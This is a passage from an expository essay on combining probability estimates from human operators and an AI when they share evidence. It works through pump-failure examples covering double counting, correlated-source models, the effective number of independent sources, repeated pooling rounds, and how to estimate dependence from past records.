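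In practice, the hardest part is usually finding the common evidence. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* assumes that the network either keeps a history of all the information it has combined or has only one route by which information can travel between any two points. With three or more sources, a pair may share evidence that a third source also has. Dividing by each pair's overlap then removes the evidence common to all three once too often, so it has to be multiplied back in. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) describes this alternation of multiplying and dividing as impractical in sensor networks with limited bandwidth, because each unit would have to recognise shared information in whatever it receives. Shared information is even harder to trace in a human operator's memory.

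### Correcting for what the operator has read

If the only common evidence is what the operator took from the AI's screen, the division has a simple form in log-odds. Her report is again h + βa, her own evidence plus the share of the AI's that she took up, so software should add the rest:

pooled log-odds = operator's report + (1 − β)·a

The extra weight on the AI is therefore 1 − β. All the rows of the table lead to the correct 8 to 1.

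| Uptake β | Operator's reported odds | Extra weight on the AI | Multiply her odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 16 to 1 | −0.5 | 1/2 |

When the operator has fully absorbed the AI's estimate, the software should use her report unchanged. In the last row she has overreacted, perhaps because the display looked more authoritative than it was. Her report counts the AI's evidence one and a half times, and the negative weight on the AI's estimate removes the extra half. The negative weight in Winkler's model follows the same logic, but the roles are reversed, because there the operator's number is used to estimate the AI's error.

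The correction can also handle evidence that the operator shared with the AI before she looked at the screen. If her own evidence already included a share λ of the AI's, only (1 − λ)·a is new, and the extra weight becomes 1 − λ − β. In the manual example λ = 0.5, and an operator who ignores the overlap and takes the AI's estimate at full strength has β = 1. The extra weight is then −0.5, which turns her odds of 8 to 1 into the correct 4 to 1.

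If an operator gives her own evidence less than full weight, the software must correct for that too. In the manual example, an operator with the radiologists' average weights, 0.88 on her own evidence and 0.26 on the AI's, would report about 2.6 to 1. The software would subtract 0.26·a from her log-odds, divide the remainder by 0.88 to recover her original 2 to 1, and then add the new half of the AI's evidence to reach 4 to 1.

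Each version depends on the right β for the case. If the software assumes 0.5 when the operator's uptake was 1, it doubles her odds of 8 to 1 and reports 16 to 1. Using an average β doesn't prevent this error, because uptake varies between people and cases.

### Models for correlated credences

Instead of asking what the operator read, a decision maker can model how much of the relevant information each source has. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar imagine a large pool of tiny pieces of information, some for the claim and some against it. The claim is true if the pool as a whole sums to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of only part of the pool and reports the resulting probability. If the operator sees a share δ_H of the pool, the AI sees a share δ_A, and both see a share c, the best weights on their two sums are

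operator: δ_A(δ_H − c) / (δ_Hδ_A − c²)
AI: δ_H(δ_A − c) / (δ_Hδ_A − c²)

As in Zeckhauser's model, a source gets zero weight if the other source already contains all of its information. So if an operator has absorbed all of the AI's information, the AI gets zero weight.

Suppose the operator and the AI each see 20% of the pool and both report 80%. The combined credence is 0.800 if they see the same information, 0.879 if half of it overlaps and 0.974 if none does. Multiplying their odds gives only 0.941, because it relies on a different but also reasonable idea of "no overlap". In the pool model, their separate information is independent before the truth is known, while multiplying odds is correct only if the information is independent given the truth.

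*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2004) models the reported log-odds as normally distributed, with one mean for true claims, another for false ones, and the same correlation ρ between sources in both cases. With an even prior and two calibrated, equally informative sources, the decision maker multiplies each source's log-odds by 1/(1 + ρ) and adds the results. This is the multiplicative pool at ρ = 0 and approaches the equal-weight logarithmic pool as ρ approaches 1. For example, reports of 70% and 80% combine to 90% at ρ = 0 and to 76% at ρ = 0.95.

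For calibrated sources that are not equally informative, the operator's weight in Kahn's model is

w_H = (1 − ρσ_A/σ_H) / (1 − ρ²)

and the AI's weight is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Here σ is the spread of a source's log-odds across cases, not the size of its errors, so a better-informed source has a larger σ because its reports move further from the prior. Suppose the AI's spread is twice the operator's, and they report the usual 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. At ρ = 0 the combined odds are 8 to 1. At ρ = 0.5 the operator's weight is zero and the result is the AI's 4 to 1, as if all her evidence came from the AI's copy of the manual.

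At ρ = 0.8 her weight is negative and the result is about 3.2 to 1, even though she too expects the pump to fail. This can happen because the decision maker compares pumps that the AI gives the same output. When the correlation is this high, the operator tends to give higher figures for the sound pumps in that group than for the failing ones. Her optimism or pessimism then mostly reflects an error she shares with the AI.

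Kahn tested the model on simulated experts. The multiplicative pool did as well as the full model when the experts were independent, but its scores fell sharply as the correlation and the number of experts grew. At a correlation of 0.5, a simple average of probabilities did about as well as the full model. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) reached a compatible result using a distribution that describes probabilities rather than log-odds and allows only positive correlation. The higher the correlation between two classifiers, the less combining them should reduce uncertainty, and at a correlation of 1 it should not reduce it at all. Even then, the model can improve on its sources, because it also learns and corrects for each classifier's tendencies.

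### When the AI combines the reports itself

So far the decision maker has been a third party who receives two reports. If the AI combines them, it already knows its own output and doesn't need to model it. Its own estimate serves as the prior, and it updates on the operator's report:

combined odds = AI's odds × P(operator's report | pump failing, AI's output) / P(operator's report | pump sound, AI's output)

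Conditioning both probabilities on the AI's output prevents double counting. The AI then compares the operator's report with what she would have said about a failing or a sound pump after seeing the same screen. If she repeats whatever the screen shows, both probabilities are 1 and her report changes nothing.

Suppose the plant has records for 200 pumps, half of which failed. For each pump, the operator saw the AI's estimate and then said whether she expected a failure.

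| AI's estimate | Operator's verdict | Pumps that failed | Pumps that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Failure | 72 | 12 |
| 80% | No failure | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | Failure | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | No failure | 12 | 72 |

The operator predicted failure for 80 of the 100 pumps that failed and 20 of the 100 that were sound, which seems to justify a likelihood ratio of 4 when she predicts failure. If the AI gives a pump an 80% chance of failure, its odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying them by this ratio gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941. But among the pumps to which the AI gave 80%, she predicted failure for 90% of those that failed and 60% of those that were sound. The correct ratio is therefore 1.5, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.857. This matches the records, in which 72 of the 84 pumps in that row failed.

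Her disagreement is more informative. When the AI gives 80% and she expects no failure, the ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, so the AI should lower its odds of failure from 4:1 to 1:1. Her overall record happens to give the same ratio, so an AI that ignored the dependence would err in this example only when she agrees with it.

The AI may also be unsure whether the operator read its estimate. Suppose it considers this as likely as not, and knows that if she did read the estimate, she added it in full. She reports 8 to 1. Either she combined the AI's 4 to 1 with private evidence of 2 to 1, or she has private evidence of 8 to 1. Suppose she finds private evidence of 2 to 1 for 50% of failing pumps and 25% of sound ones, and evidence of 8 to 1 for only 8% and 1%. The likelihood ratio of her report is then

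(0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 2.23

The combined odds are about 8.9 to 1, a probability of 0.899. They would be 8 to 1 if we knew she had read the estimate and 32 to 1 if we knew she hadn't. They are close to 8 to 1 because strong private evidence is rare, so it is more likely that her report is this confident because she read the estimate.

### Does the AI's prior decide the result?

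An AI that combines reports in this way uses its own estimate as the prior and relies on its own model of how the operator behaves. One may object that the result reflects the AI's assumptions more than her judgment. In the models above, two reports of 80% led to anything from 0.800 to 0.974, and the reports alone were not enough to determine which figure was right. A confident AI is also hard to correct. Suppose a faulty sensor leads it to odds of 99 to 1, and the operator disagrees because she has noticed that the sensor is loose. If her disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the AI still ends at odds of about 25 to 1, or a probability of 0.961.

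Bayesians usually reply that other methods make such assumptions too. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* (1995) examines the linear, harmonic and logarithmic pools and relates the choice of a formula to the decision maker's joint distribution for the experts' opinions. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar likewise argue that essentially any probability model for combining forecasts must specify a prior for the event. Averaging log-odds with equal weights also involves an assumption, though a plant that does this may not realize it. In Kahn's model, this average is right for two calibrated and equally informative sources only in the limit where they are perfectly correlated. With an explicit model, others can at least see the assumption, dispute it and check it against outcomes.

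Kahn's model also reduces the privilege of the decision maker's own opinion, because its prior represents only what everyone involved already knows. The model treats a decision maker with private information as one more expert, with his own bias, calibration and correlation with the others. The AI's estimate would then be open to the same corrections as the operator's. If past cases show that the AI's log-odds are twice as large as its evidence warrants, the model halves them, and 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1. If the operator's disagreement still has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, it lowers the odds to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 0.713.

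This reply shows that someone has to choose a prior, but not that the AI should choose it. The correction in the last example helps because it comes from recorded outcomes. An AI that judged its own calibration from the loose sensor's readings might find nothing to correct and stay at 0.961. Developers who let an AI combine its estimate with its operator's therefore have reason to set the calibration and dependence terms from outside the AI, even if the AI does the rest of the calculation.

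## What changes with many operators or repeated rounds?

A plant may ask twenty operators about a pump after all of them have read the same AI estimate of 4 to 1. Suppose none of them has any evidence of their own, and each adopts a quarter of the AI's log-odds. Each then reports 1.41 to 1, a credence of 0.586. Multiplying their reports gives 1,024 to 1, and including the AI's own estimate gives 4,096 to 1, although the evidence still supports only 4 to 1. If n operators adopt an average fraction β of the AI's log-odds, the multiplicative pool counts the AI's evidence 1 + nβ times, so even slight deference to the AI causes a large error when enough operators defer.

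### How many independent sources are twenty operators worth?

Suppose n operators each estimate how many weeks the pump has left. Their errors have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ once the truth is fixed. The variance of their average is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent operators would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

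effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.4, twenty operators are equivalent to 20/8.6 ≈ 2.3 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number rises toward 1/ρ = 2.5 but never exceeds it.

| Operators | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 2.33 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

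*Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits this comparison to Clemen and Winkler, who also derived upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources and found them "remarkably low". The value of each additional source can fall very quickly. At ρ = 0.4, the second operator adds 0.43 of an independent source, and the twentieth adds less than 0.01. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reviews further cases, including some where the equivalent number of independent sources is exact and others where it is only bounded.

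The effective number also applies to probabilities under Kahn's model of correlated log-odds. If the prior is even and the operators are calibrated and equally informative, the pooled log-odds equal the average log-odds times the effective number. Twenty operators who all report 80% at ρ = 0.4 therefore justify odds of 4^2.33, or about 25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.962. If they were independent, the odds would be about a trillion to 1. At ρ = 0.4, even a thousand operators at 80% could not justify odds of more than 32 to 1.

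Reading the AI's estimate can easily produce a correlation of 0.4. Suppose the AI and the unaided operators are equally accurate and err independently, and each operator then moves a share w of the way towards the AI's number. Any two operators now share w times the AI's error, and the correlation between them is

ρ = w² / ((1 − w)² + w²)

This gives 0.40 at w = 0.45 and 0.60 at w = 0.55, the weight that Liu and Sinchaisri fitted for personal AI shown on its own. At 0.60, any number of operators is equivalent to at most 1.7 independent ones.

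Reading the AI's screen can make every operator more accurate and still make their average less accurate. At w = 0.45, it cuts each operator's error variance by about half, from σ² to 0.505σ². But the average of twenty operators has an error variance of 0.218σ² after reading, compared with 0.050σ² if none of them had read the screen. Averaging can't remove the AI's error because it is in every report. With these numbers, reading improves the average of up to three operators and worsens the average of four or more.

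The limit of 1/ρ applies to someone who has only the operators' reports. Software that also has the AI's estimate could subtract the operators' uptake and recover their private evidence, as it could for a single operator. It would need only their average uptake to correct the sum of their log-odds, but any error in that average is multiplied by the number of operators. With twenty operators, underestimating the average uptake by 0.05 leaves one extra copy of the AI's evidence in the result.

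### What averaging does to evidence that everyone has read

Averaging avoids the runaway odds but loses most of what the operators know privately. If operator i has private evidence h_i and all of them have uptake β, the average of their log-odds is

(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)/n + βa

With n operators, each operator's private evidence gets a weight of 1/n, while the AI's evidence gets a weight of β regardless of n. The AI's evidence therefore counts nβ times as much as any one operator's, though the two should have equal weight.

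Suppose twenty operators inspect the pump on different shifts, and each finds independent evidence of 1.2 to 1 against failure. Each also fully incorporates the AI's odds of 4 to 1 in favour of failure, and so reports 3.33 to 1, or 77%. Any average of these reports is also 77%. But the operators' private evidence together amounts to 1.2^20, or 38 to 1 against failure. Combined with the AI's odds, it gives a correct probability of failure of 9.4%. Multiplying the reported odds is even worse than averaging, because it gives more than a hundred billion to 1 in favour of failure if the software includes the AI's estimate again.

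Economists have studied this problem in company earnings forecasts. In *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) showed mathematically that the mean gives too much weight to analysts' common information relative to their private information. They proposed improving the mean by adding a positive multiple of its latest change. For example, if the mean forecast has just risen from $1.00 to $1.10 a share, the adjusted forecast is above $1.10. This probably works because the change contains new private information that the mean underweights.

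Satopää credits Granger with an early version of this result in 1989. Satopää also argues that averaging underweights private evidence but does not double count shared evidence, and that holds here too. At β = 1, the average above gives the AI's evidence its correct weight of 1, but gives each operator's own evidence only a twentieth of its correct weight. Discounting the AI's evidence would not fix this underweighting.

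Averaging works well if people have little private evidence to lose. In Satopää's example, 787 people at a 1906 country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their mean was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. They had all looked at the same animal, and their guesses differed mainly in how they judged it. Averaging removes such errors of judgment if they are independent. It would not have removed an error they all shared, such as one caused by a sign beside the ox giving a false weight. *Neutral Pivoting*, a 2024 paper on correcting such averages by also asking people to predict others' answers, notes that bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows.

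### An experiment with public and private draws

Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, measured how shared evidence affects a pool that multiplies people's probabilities. In each round, one of ten states was true, and an urn held three balls for that state and one for each of the others. Players saw some draws privately and some publicly, then spread 100 tickets over the states, with payoffs that rewarded honest probabilities. The researchers adjusted the players' probabilities for attitudes to risk, multiplied them, and compared the result with the probabilities justified by all the draws together.

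The table gives the pool's error as a percentage of the error from treating all ten states as equally likely. The last column gives this percentage after the researchers used their knowledge of the public draws to remove the extra copies.

| Draws seen by the players | Multiplicative pool | With public draws corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Private only (five sessions) | 14 to 28 | – |
| Two private, two public (two sessions) | 157 and 205 | 21 and 18 |
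| Three private, one public | 152 | 22 |
| Three private, one public seen by half the players | 60 | 44 |
| Three private, one of two different public draws | 58 | 31 |

In three sessions, the pool was worse than no information. The session with one public draw for everyone shows why. It had eleven players, so the pool counted that draw eleven times. On average, the 33 private draws would include about eight balls for the true state and just under three for any given wrong state. Three quarters of public draws show a wrong state, and the eleven counts then bring that state to about fourteen balls, against eight for the true one. In a sample round from this session, the pool wrongly peaked at the state shown in the public draw.

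The corrected figures are close to those from the sessions without public draws, at least where all players had seen the same public draws. This suggests that the players combined their own evidence reasonably well and that most of the error came from the pooling. In practice, the software has no list of what everyone has seen. When Chen and colleagues relied on players' guesses about what the others knew, they recovered part of the gain in four of the five sessions, but in the other the correction made the result slightly worse.

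The same players also took part in a trading market, which was less accurate than the corrected pool, but public draws did not noticeably harm it. Other kinds of market may be more vulnerable to public information. Bullen and Mckenzie (2010), in *Pari-Mutuel Information Aggregation Mechanisms with Public Knowledge*, found a "public knowledge bias" in experimental betting markets where players had both private and public information.

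### Thirty-two reports on one document

Bara ran a similar test with language-model agents to see how a pool's stated uncertainty changes as the number of reports grows. His model of several readers and one document leads to the effective-number formula, where ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the document.

This experiment produced the correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier. Each agent was a separate call to a small language model. Each memo gave three figures for calculating a fictional company's quarterly revenue: one segment's sales, a second segment's sales as a percentage of the first's, and a third segment's growth over the previous quarter. The total calculated from these figures differed from the true revenue by a random error. The model could not have learned the revenues in training because the companies were invented.

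Bara combined the reports using a naive rule that treated them all as independent and a corrected rule that accounted for which ones came from the same memo. Each rule gave an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive rule's interval contained it for 94.0% of 300 companies with one report, but for only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. With 32 reports, the naive rule's typical error was about 5.5 times the standard deviation it calculated.

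The additional reports improved the estimate very little. The error variance fell from 9,177 for one report to 7,510 for the average of 32, so the 32 reports were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The formula gives the same figure if ρ includes both the memo's error and the correlation of 0.72 between the agents' reading errors.

That correlation also explains why the corrected rule was not fully reliable. The rule accounted for which reports shared a memo but treated the agents' errors in reading it as independent, and its coverage ranged from 85.0% to 94.0%. A version that allowed for correlated reading errors had coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara calls this version exploratory because he decided to test it after seeing the simpler one fail, though he estimated its parameters from 100 other companies.

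In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the naive rule covered the truth for 40.0% of companies and the corrected rule for 86.0%. When every report had its own memo, both rules covered it for 92.7%. So the naive rule fails because the reports share a source, not because there are many of them. The corrected rule used a record of that source, which generally can't be identified from the reports alone.

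The agents were copies of a model, so their correlation of 0.72 is weak evidence about a group of engineers. Twenty engineers would probably misread a memo in more varied ways, and each might know something about the company that the memo left out, whereas the agents had no private evidence. The arithmetic still applies, because a rule that assumes independence narrows its interval with every report, whoever wrote it. How badly the interval then fails depends on the correlation among the people concerned, which someone would have to measure. If the engineers each had the same language model summarise the memo, they might resemble Bara's agents more closely.

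### Sending the pooled estimate round again

A single operator can produce the same inflation if she and the software exchange estimates repeatedly. In the running example, suppose she sees the correct pooled odds of 8 to 1 and submits them as her own opinion. The software then multiplies them by the AI's 4 to 1 again, which raises the pool to 32 to 1. Another round raises it to 128 to 1, although nobody has looked at the pump since the start.

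| Round | Multiplicative pool | Credence | Logarithmic pool | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 | 2.83 to 1 | 0.739 |
| 2 | 32 to 1 | 0.970 | 3.36 to 1 | 0.771 |
| 3 | 128 to 1 | 0.992 | 3.67 to 1 | 0.786 |
| Many | no limit | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |

After r rounds, the multiplicative pool's log-odds are h + ra, so the operator's evidence still counts once but the AI's counts r times. If the AI also adopts the pooled estimate each time, the log-odds double every round, and odds of 8 to 1 become 64 to 1 and then 4,096 to 1.

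Partial adoption slows the growth but may not stop it. If the operator moves halfway in log-odds from her latest report to each new pool, her odds still double every round. The growth has a limit only if she starts again from her own evidence each round and adds a fixed share of the latest pool. With a share of one half, the pool rises from 8 to 1 towards 64 to 1.

The equal-weight logarithmic pool, in the right-hand columns, has the opposite fault. Every round halves the weight of the operator's original evidence until only the AI's remains. If the bearings had sounded healthy, the correct odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of failure, but repeated averaging would still end at 4 to 1. Plant staff who watched the two figures converge might mistake this for growing agreement, when the operator's observation had stopped affecting the result.

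Engineers who work on sensor networks call this data incest. Bara cites a 2003 work by McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy on estimates that return to their sender as part of another unit's estimate. If the sender treats the returned estimate as new, it counts its own observations again and understates its uncertainty. With one operator and one AI, dividing out the common evidence keeps the pooled odds at 8 to 1 in every round.

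The AI's influence is harder to track with twenty operators who also talk to one another. The AI's estimate may reach an operator from the screen, from a colleague who read the screen, and from a shift report that quotes the colleague. Software that removes only what it displayed to that operator would leave the other copies in place. Bara did not test chains in which one agent passes a report to the next.

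### Experts who confer before they report

Fernandes (2026), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, studies a single round of such conversations. In his model, n experts make equally accurate estimates with the same correlation ρ. Each sees the estimates of certain colleagues, averages them with their own and reports the result. A decision maker who doesn't know who talked to whom then averages the reports. The final estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is

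σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)Q]

where Q depends on the pattern of conversations. If every expert consults the same number of colleagues, Q is 1/n and talking does no harm. Q is much higher when everyone consults one central expert and nobody else. Each of the others then reports the midpoint between their own estimate and the central one. With a large group, the central expert's estimate makes up about half of the final average, and Q approaches (1/2)² = 1/4.

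With 100 experts and ρ = 0.2, this star-shaped pattern raises the variance by 91% compared with averaging the original estimates. At ρ = 0.8 the increase is only 6%, because the experts had little independent information to lose. Fernandes finds that the best number of experts to consult in a star is 15, but the exact number hardly matters, since at ρ = 0 the variance is 0.242σ² with 15 experts and 0.248σ² with 100.

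An AI whose estimate appears on every operator's screen is in much the same position as Fernandes's central expert, except that the central expert also reads everyone else's estimates and is no more accurate than the other experts. A very accurate AI should get more weight than one operator. But its influence here comes from the number of people who read its estimate, and would be as large if the AI were inaccurate.

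The patterns that don't harm accuracy in this model can still make the pooled estimate seem more precise than it is. Suppose twenty independent operators all see one another's estimates, so that each reports the average of all twenty. Averaging their identical reports gives the same number, with a variance of σ²/20. A rule that treated them as twenty independent reports, each with that variance, would give a variance of σ²/400.

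People may also react to a shared error by relying more on one another. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) measured each group's shared bias as how far its first answers lay, on average, from the evidence. Groups with a larger shared bias made larger errors, even after accounting for each participant's own starting bias and confidence. Their members also gave more weight to their peers' answers in later rounds. These findings are statistical associations, and the shared bias did not come from an AI, but an AI estimate that everyone reads before the first round could create a bias of this kind.

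Exchanging estimates can also help. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three language models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and revised. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same background information, the error of their median forecast, measured by log loss, fell by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The gain is uncertain because it was the only significant result among four comparisons and would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The models also exchanged forecasts only once, and the researchers took the median instead of multiplying odds, so repeated counting had little chance to build up.

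## Can the dependence be estimated?

Every correction for dependence needs a number, such as the operator's uptake β, the overlap λ or the error correlation ρ, and the credences themselves don't contain it. Bara proves this for a simple case. Two reports on a yes-or-no question with an even prior each have a probability p of being right, and both are "yes". If the second copies the first, the correct credence is p. If the two are conditionally independent, it is

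p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.7, these are the 0.700 and 0.845 given earlier. A rule that uses only the reports and p must give the same answer in both situations, so it can't be correct in both. The midpoint, 0.772, is off by 0.072 in each situation, and any other answer is further off in at least one.

Someone who initially considers copying and independence equally likely can still compute a credence of 0.753. This is below the midpoint between the credences for copying and independence because agreement is a sign of copying. Copies always agree, while independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time. But the initial even chance of copying has to come from somewhere other than the two reports.

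A developer might look for dependence in the wording of the reports. Bara tested software that groups reports by the similarity of their written explanations and counts each group as one source. For each of 200 invented companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four separate ones. Bara then replaced the explanations with stock descriptions of the task, worded alike in some cases and differently in others. The wording changed the average number of groups by 1.43, while the number of memos changed it by 0.04. The stock descriptions didn't depend on the memos, so the number of memos was bound to have almost no effect. The test shows that wording can mislead such software, but it doesn't show how often real explanations would.

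The theorem applies to a single pair of reports. Over many questions, copying becomes detectable. If the operator and the AI are each right only 70% of the time but agree on 98 questions out of 100, the operator can't be judging independently.

### How many past cases are enough?

Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, ask how many past cases are needed to learn a good pooling rule. In their model, each of n experts observes one of m possible signals and reports the probability it implies. The designer of the rule doesn't know how the signals relate to one another or to the outcome, but has past reports and outcomes from the same process that will generate future cases. The rule's average squared distance from the ideal Bayesian probability must be at most ε, so an ε of 0.01 allows a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

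If the signals can depend on one another in any way, the designer needs at least on the order of m^(n−2)/ε past cases, and m^n/ε² are enough. If the signals are conditionally independent, 1/ε² cases are enough, whatever the values of n and m. The table shows how the number of cases grows with n when m = 10 and ε = 0.01. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the entries are not literal numbers of cases.

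| Experts | Any dependence, at least | Any dependence, enough | Conditional independence, enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10² | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10⁴ |

Under conditional independence, the designer knows the formula, which multiplies the odds and divides out the extra copies of the prior, and lacks only the base rate. Without that assumption, every combination of signals can have its own probability of failure, as in the earlier example of vibration and temperature. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of experts.

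For one operator and one AI, the lower bound is 1/ε, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning their dependence from a record of reasonable length. The bound is much higher for a plant with twenty operators. The last column doesn't apply to such a plant, because it assumes conditional independence, and operators who have read the same screen are not conditionally independent.

Lin and Chen list four earlier studies of forecast aggregation, which had between 24 and 100 cases. Small samples are a common explanation for the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that a simple average beats more sophisticated rules fitted to past data.

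A designer can estimate the dependence from fewer cases by restricting its form. For example, twenty operators have 190 pairwise error correlations, but if the designer assumes they are all equal, there is only one number to estimate. This helps only if the assumption is roughly true, which is also hard to check from a short record.

### What fifty cases can show

Suppose the plant assumes normally distributed errors and needs only the correlation between the operator's errors and the AI's. It has 50 pumps for which both estimated the remaining weeks and which have since failed. The operator's typical error is twice the AI's (σ_H = 2, σ_A = 1), and the correlation in the sample is 0.5. A rough standard error for a correlation is

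(1 − ρ²)/√n = 0.75/7.07 = 0.106

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.29 to 0.71. Over that range, the operator's optimal weight in the combined estimate falls from about +0.11 to −0.19, so it is unclear whether a higher estimate from her should raise or lower the combined figure.

In this example, the uncertainty about ρ adds little to the error variance. If ρ is really 0.5, her optimal weight is zero and the combined error variance is 1.00. Giving her a weight of +0.11 raises it to 1.04, and −0.19 raises it to 1.11. An estimate of 0.6 would need about 160 cases before its interval excluded 0.5, and the correct weight would then reduce the variance by only 1.5%. For an estimate of 0.8, fewer than 20 cases are enough to exclude 0.5, and the correct weight reduces the variance by 20%. We can therefore detect the strong dependence that matters most from a modest number of past cases, provided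 that the model is right and future cases resemble past ones.

Estimating ρ takes more data for yes-or-no questions. Because ρ describes errors with the outcome held fixed, the plant would have to estimate it separately for pumps that fail and pumps that don't. If only five of the 50 pumps failed, the data from those five would be compatible with anything from no correlation to an almost perfect one.

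### Why records of people and AI are hard to use

Important events are often rare, and even a long record may contain few of the cases that matter. In the earlier record of 200 pumps, the operator's agreement with an AI estimate of 80% had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That figure depends on just 20 sound pumps, 12 of which she had expected to fail. The 95% interval for 12 out of 20 is about 39% to 78%, so even with the other figures held fixed, the ratio could be between 1.2 and 2.3, and the combined credence between 0.82 and 0.90.

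Developers also replace AI models, and a new model may have different information and make different errors. The plant then has to decide how much of its old record to keep. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated a similar choice for a team that repeatedly picks one of three ways of organising its work. When the best option stayed the same, keeping all the evidence gave a net value per task of 0.480, against 0.452 for using only the current round's. When the ranking changed halfway through, a team that kept everything was still at 0.483 in the last eight of 48 rounds, while a team that kept only about the latest eight rounds of evidence reached 0.722. The simulation concerned working arrangements, but an error correlation estimated with the old model can mislead in the same way after the model is replaced.

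The influence of AI advice varies between people and questions, so a single correlation for the whole record may not fit anyone. Past human answers may also already include AI advice. Suppose the operators and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent before any advice, but in half of the archived cases the operator moved 45% of the way towards the AI's number. The error correlation is zero in the cases without advice and 0.63 in the others. Across the whole archive it is 0.26, which is wrong for both halves. The plant may be unable to tell which cases involved advice, because operators can consult a chatbot on their own phones.

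### Copying or shared error?

Even a complete record of answers and outcomes can leave the cause of agreement open. Wang considers two equally capable AI agents, one of which proposes an answer that the other reviews. Let q be the probability that either is wrong by itself, ρ the probability that a common error process determines both private answers, and η the probability that the reviewer copies the proposal. The two publicly disagree with probability

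2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)(1 − η)

Swapping ρ and η leaves this unchanged. With q = 0.1, a reviewer who copies 80% of the time produces the same public record as one who never copies but shares the proposer's error process 80% of the time. The two cases differ only if the reviewer can't see the proposal.

| | Frequent copying (ρ = 0, η = 0.8) | Frequent shared error (ρ = 0.8, η = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, proposal visible | 3.6% | 3.6% |
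| Both wrong, proposal visible | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Disagreement, proposal hidden | 18% | 3.6% |
| Both wrong, proposal hidden | 1% | 8.2% |

Hiding the proposal restores an independent check in the first case but has no effect in the second. A manager who looked only at the public record would have no basis for deciding whether to hide the proposal.

Both agents in Wang's example are machines, but the same ambiguity arises with an operator and an AI. Any pattern of answers an operator gives after seeing the screen could also have come from an operator who ignored it, if her own errors happened to fit that pattern. Knowing how accurate she was before the plant installed the AI would help, because copying usually pulls a person's accuracy towards the AI's. But she may also have learned or changed her methods since then.

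### Varying who sees the estimate

Wang describes two ways to separate copying from shared error. The first records a reviewer's private answer, then shows the proposal and records the second answer. Among cases where the two parties first disagreed, the share in which the reviewer switches estimates η. The second method decides at random whether the reviewer sees the proposal, and estimates η as

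1 − (disagreement when visible / disagreement when hidden)

With the figures in the table, this gives 1 − 3.6/18 = 0.8 for the copier and 1 − 3.6/3.6 = 0 for the reviewer with shared errors.

A similar experiment could measure the operator's uptake, which is a matter of degree. The plant would show her the AI's estimate for a random half of the pumps and plot her log-odds against the AI's in each half. If her uptake is constant, the slope is β higher in the half where she saw the estimate. Slopes of 0.3 without the estimate and 0.8 with it would mean that β = 0.5. The remaining slope of 0.3 includes both the overlap λ and the harmless association described earlier, and separating the two requires data on outcomes.

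Paired answers give more information about each case because they show how far the operator moved on that question. But they are reliable only if writing down a first answer doesn't change how she responds to the AI. Wang's simulation assumes it doesn't. Randomised exposure avoids that assumption, but it gives only one answer per case and so measures an average effect. Neither method is perfect if hiding the screen makes the operator inspect the pump more carefully than she normally would.

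The measurements can also cost more than they are worth. In Wang's simulated environment with frequent copying, teams that used either method to choose a review arrangement had an error rate of about 1.8%, compared with 9.8% for a team that had the same paired records but assumed nobody copied. A team that always kept reviewers blind and bought no measurements had an error rate of 3.5%, but its net value was slightly higher than that of the team that used paired answers to choose its arrangement, 0.871 against 0.861. In five of the six environments, paired measurement cost more than it gained over blind review. These results depend on prices that Wang chose, and no people took part.

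### Fitting a model to past answers

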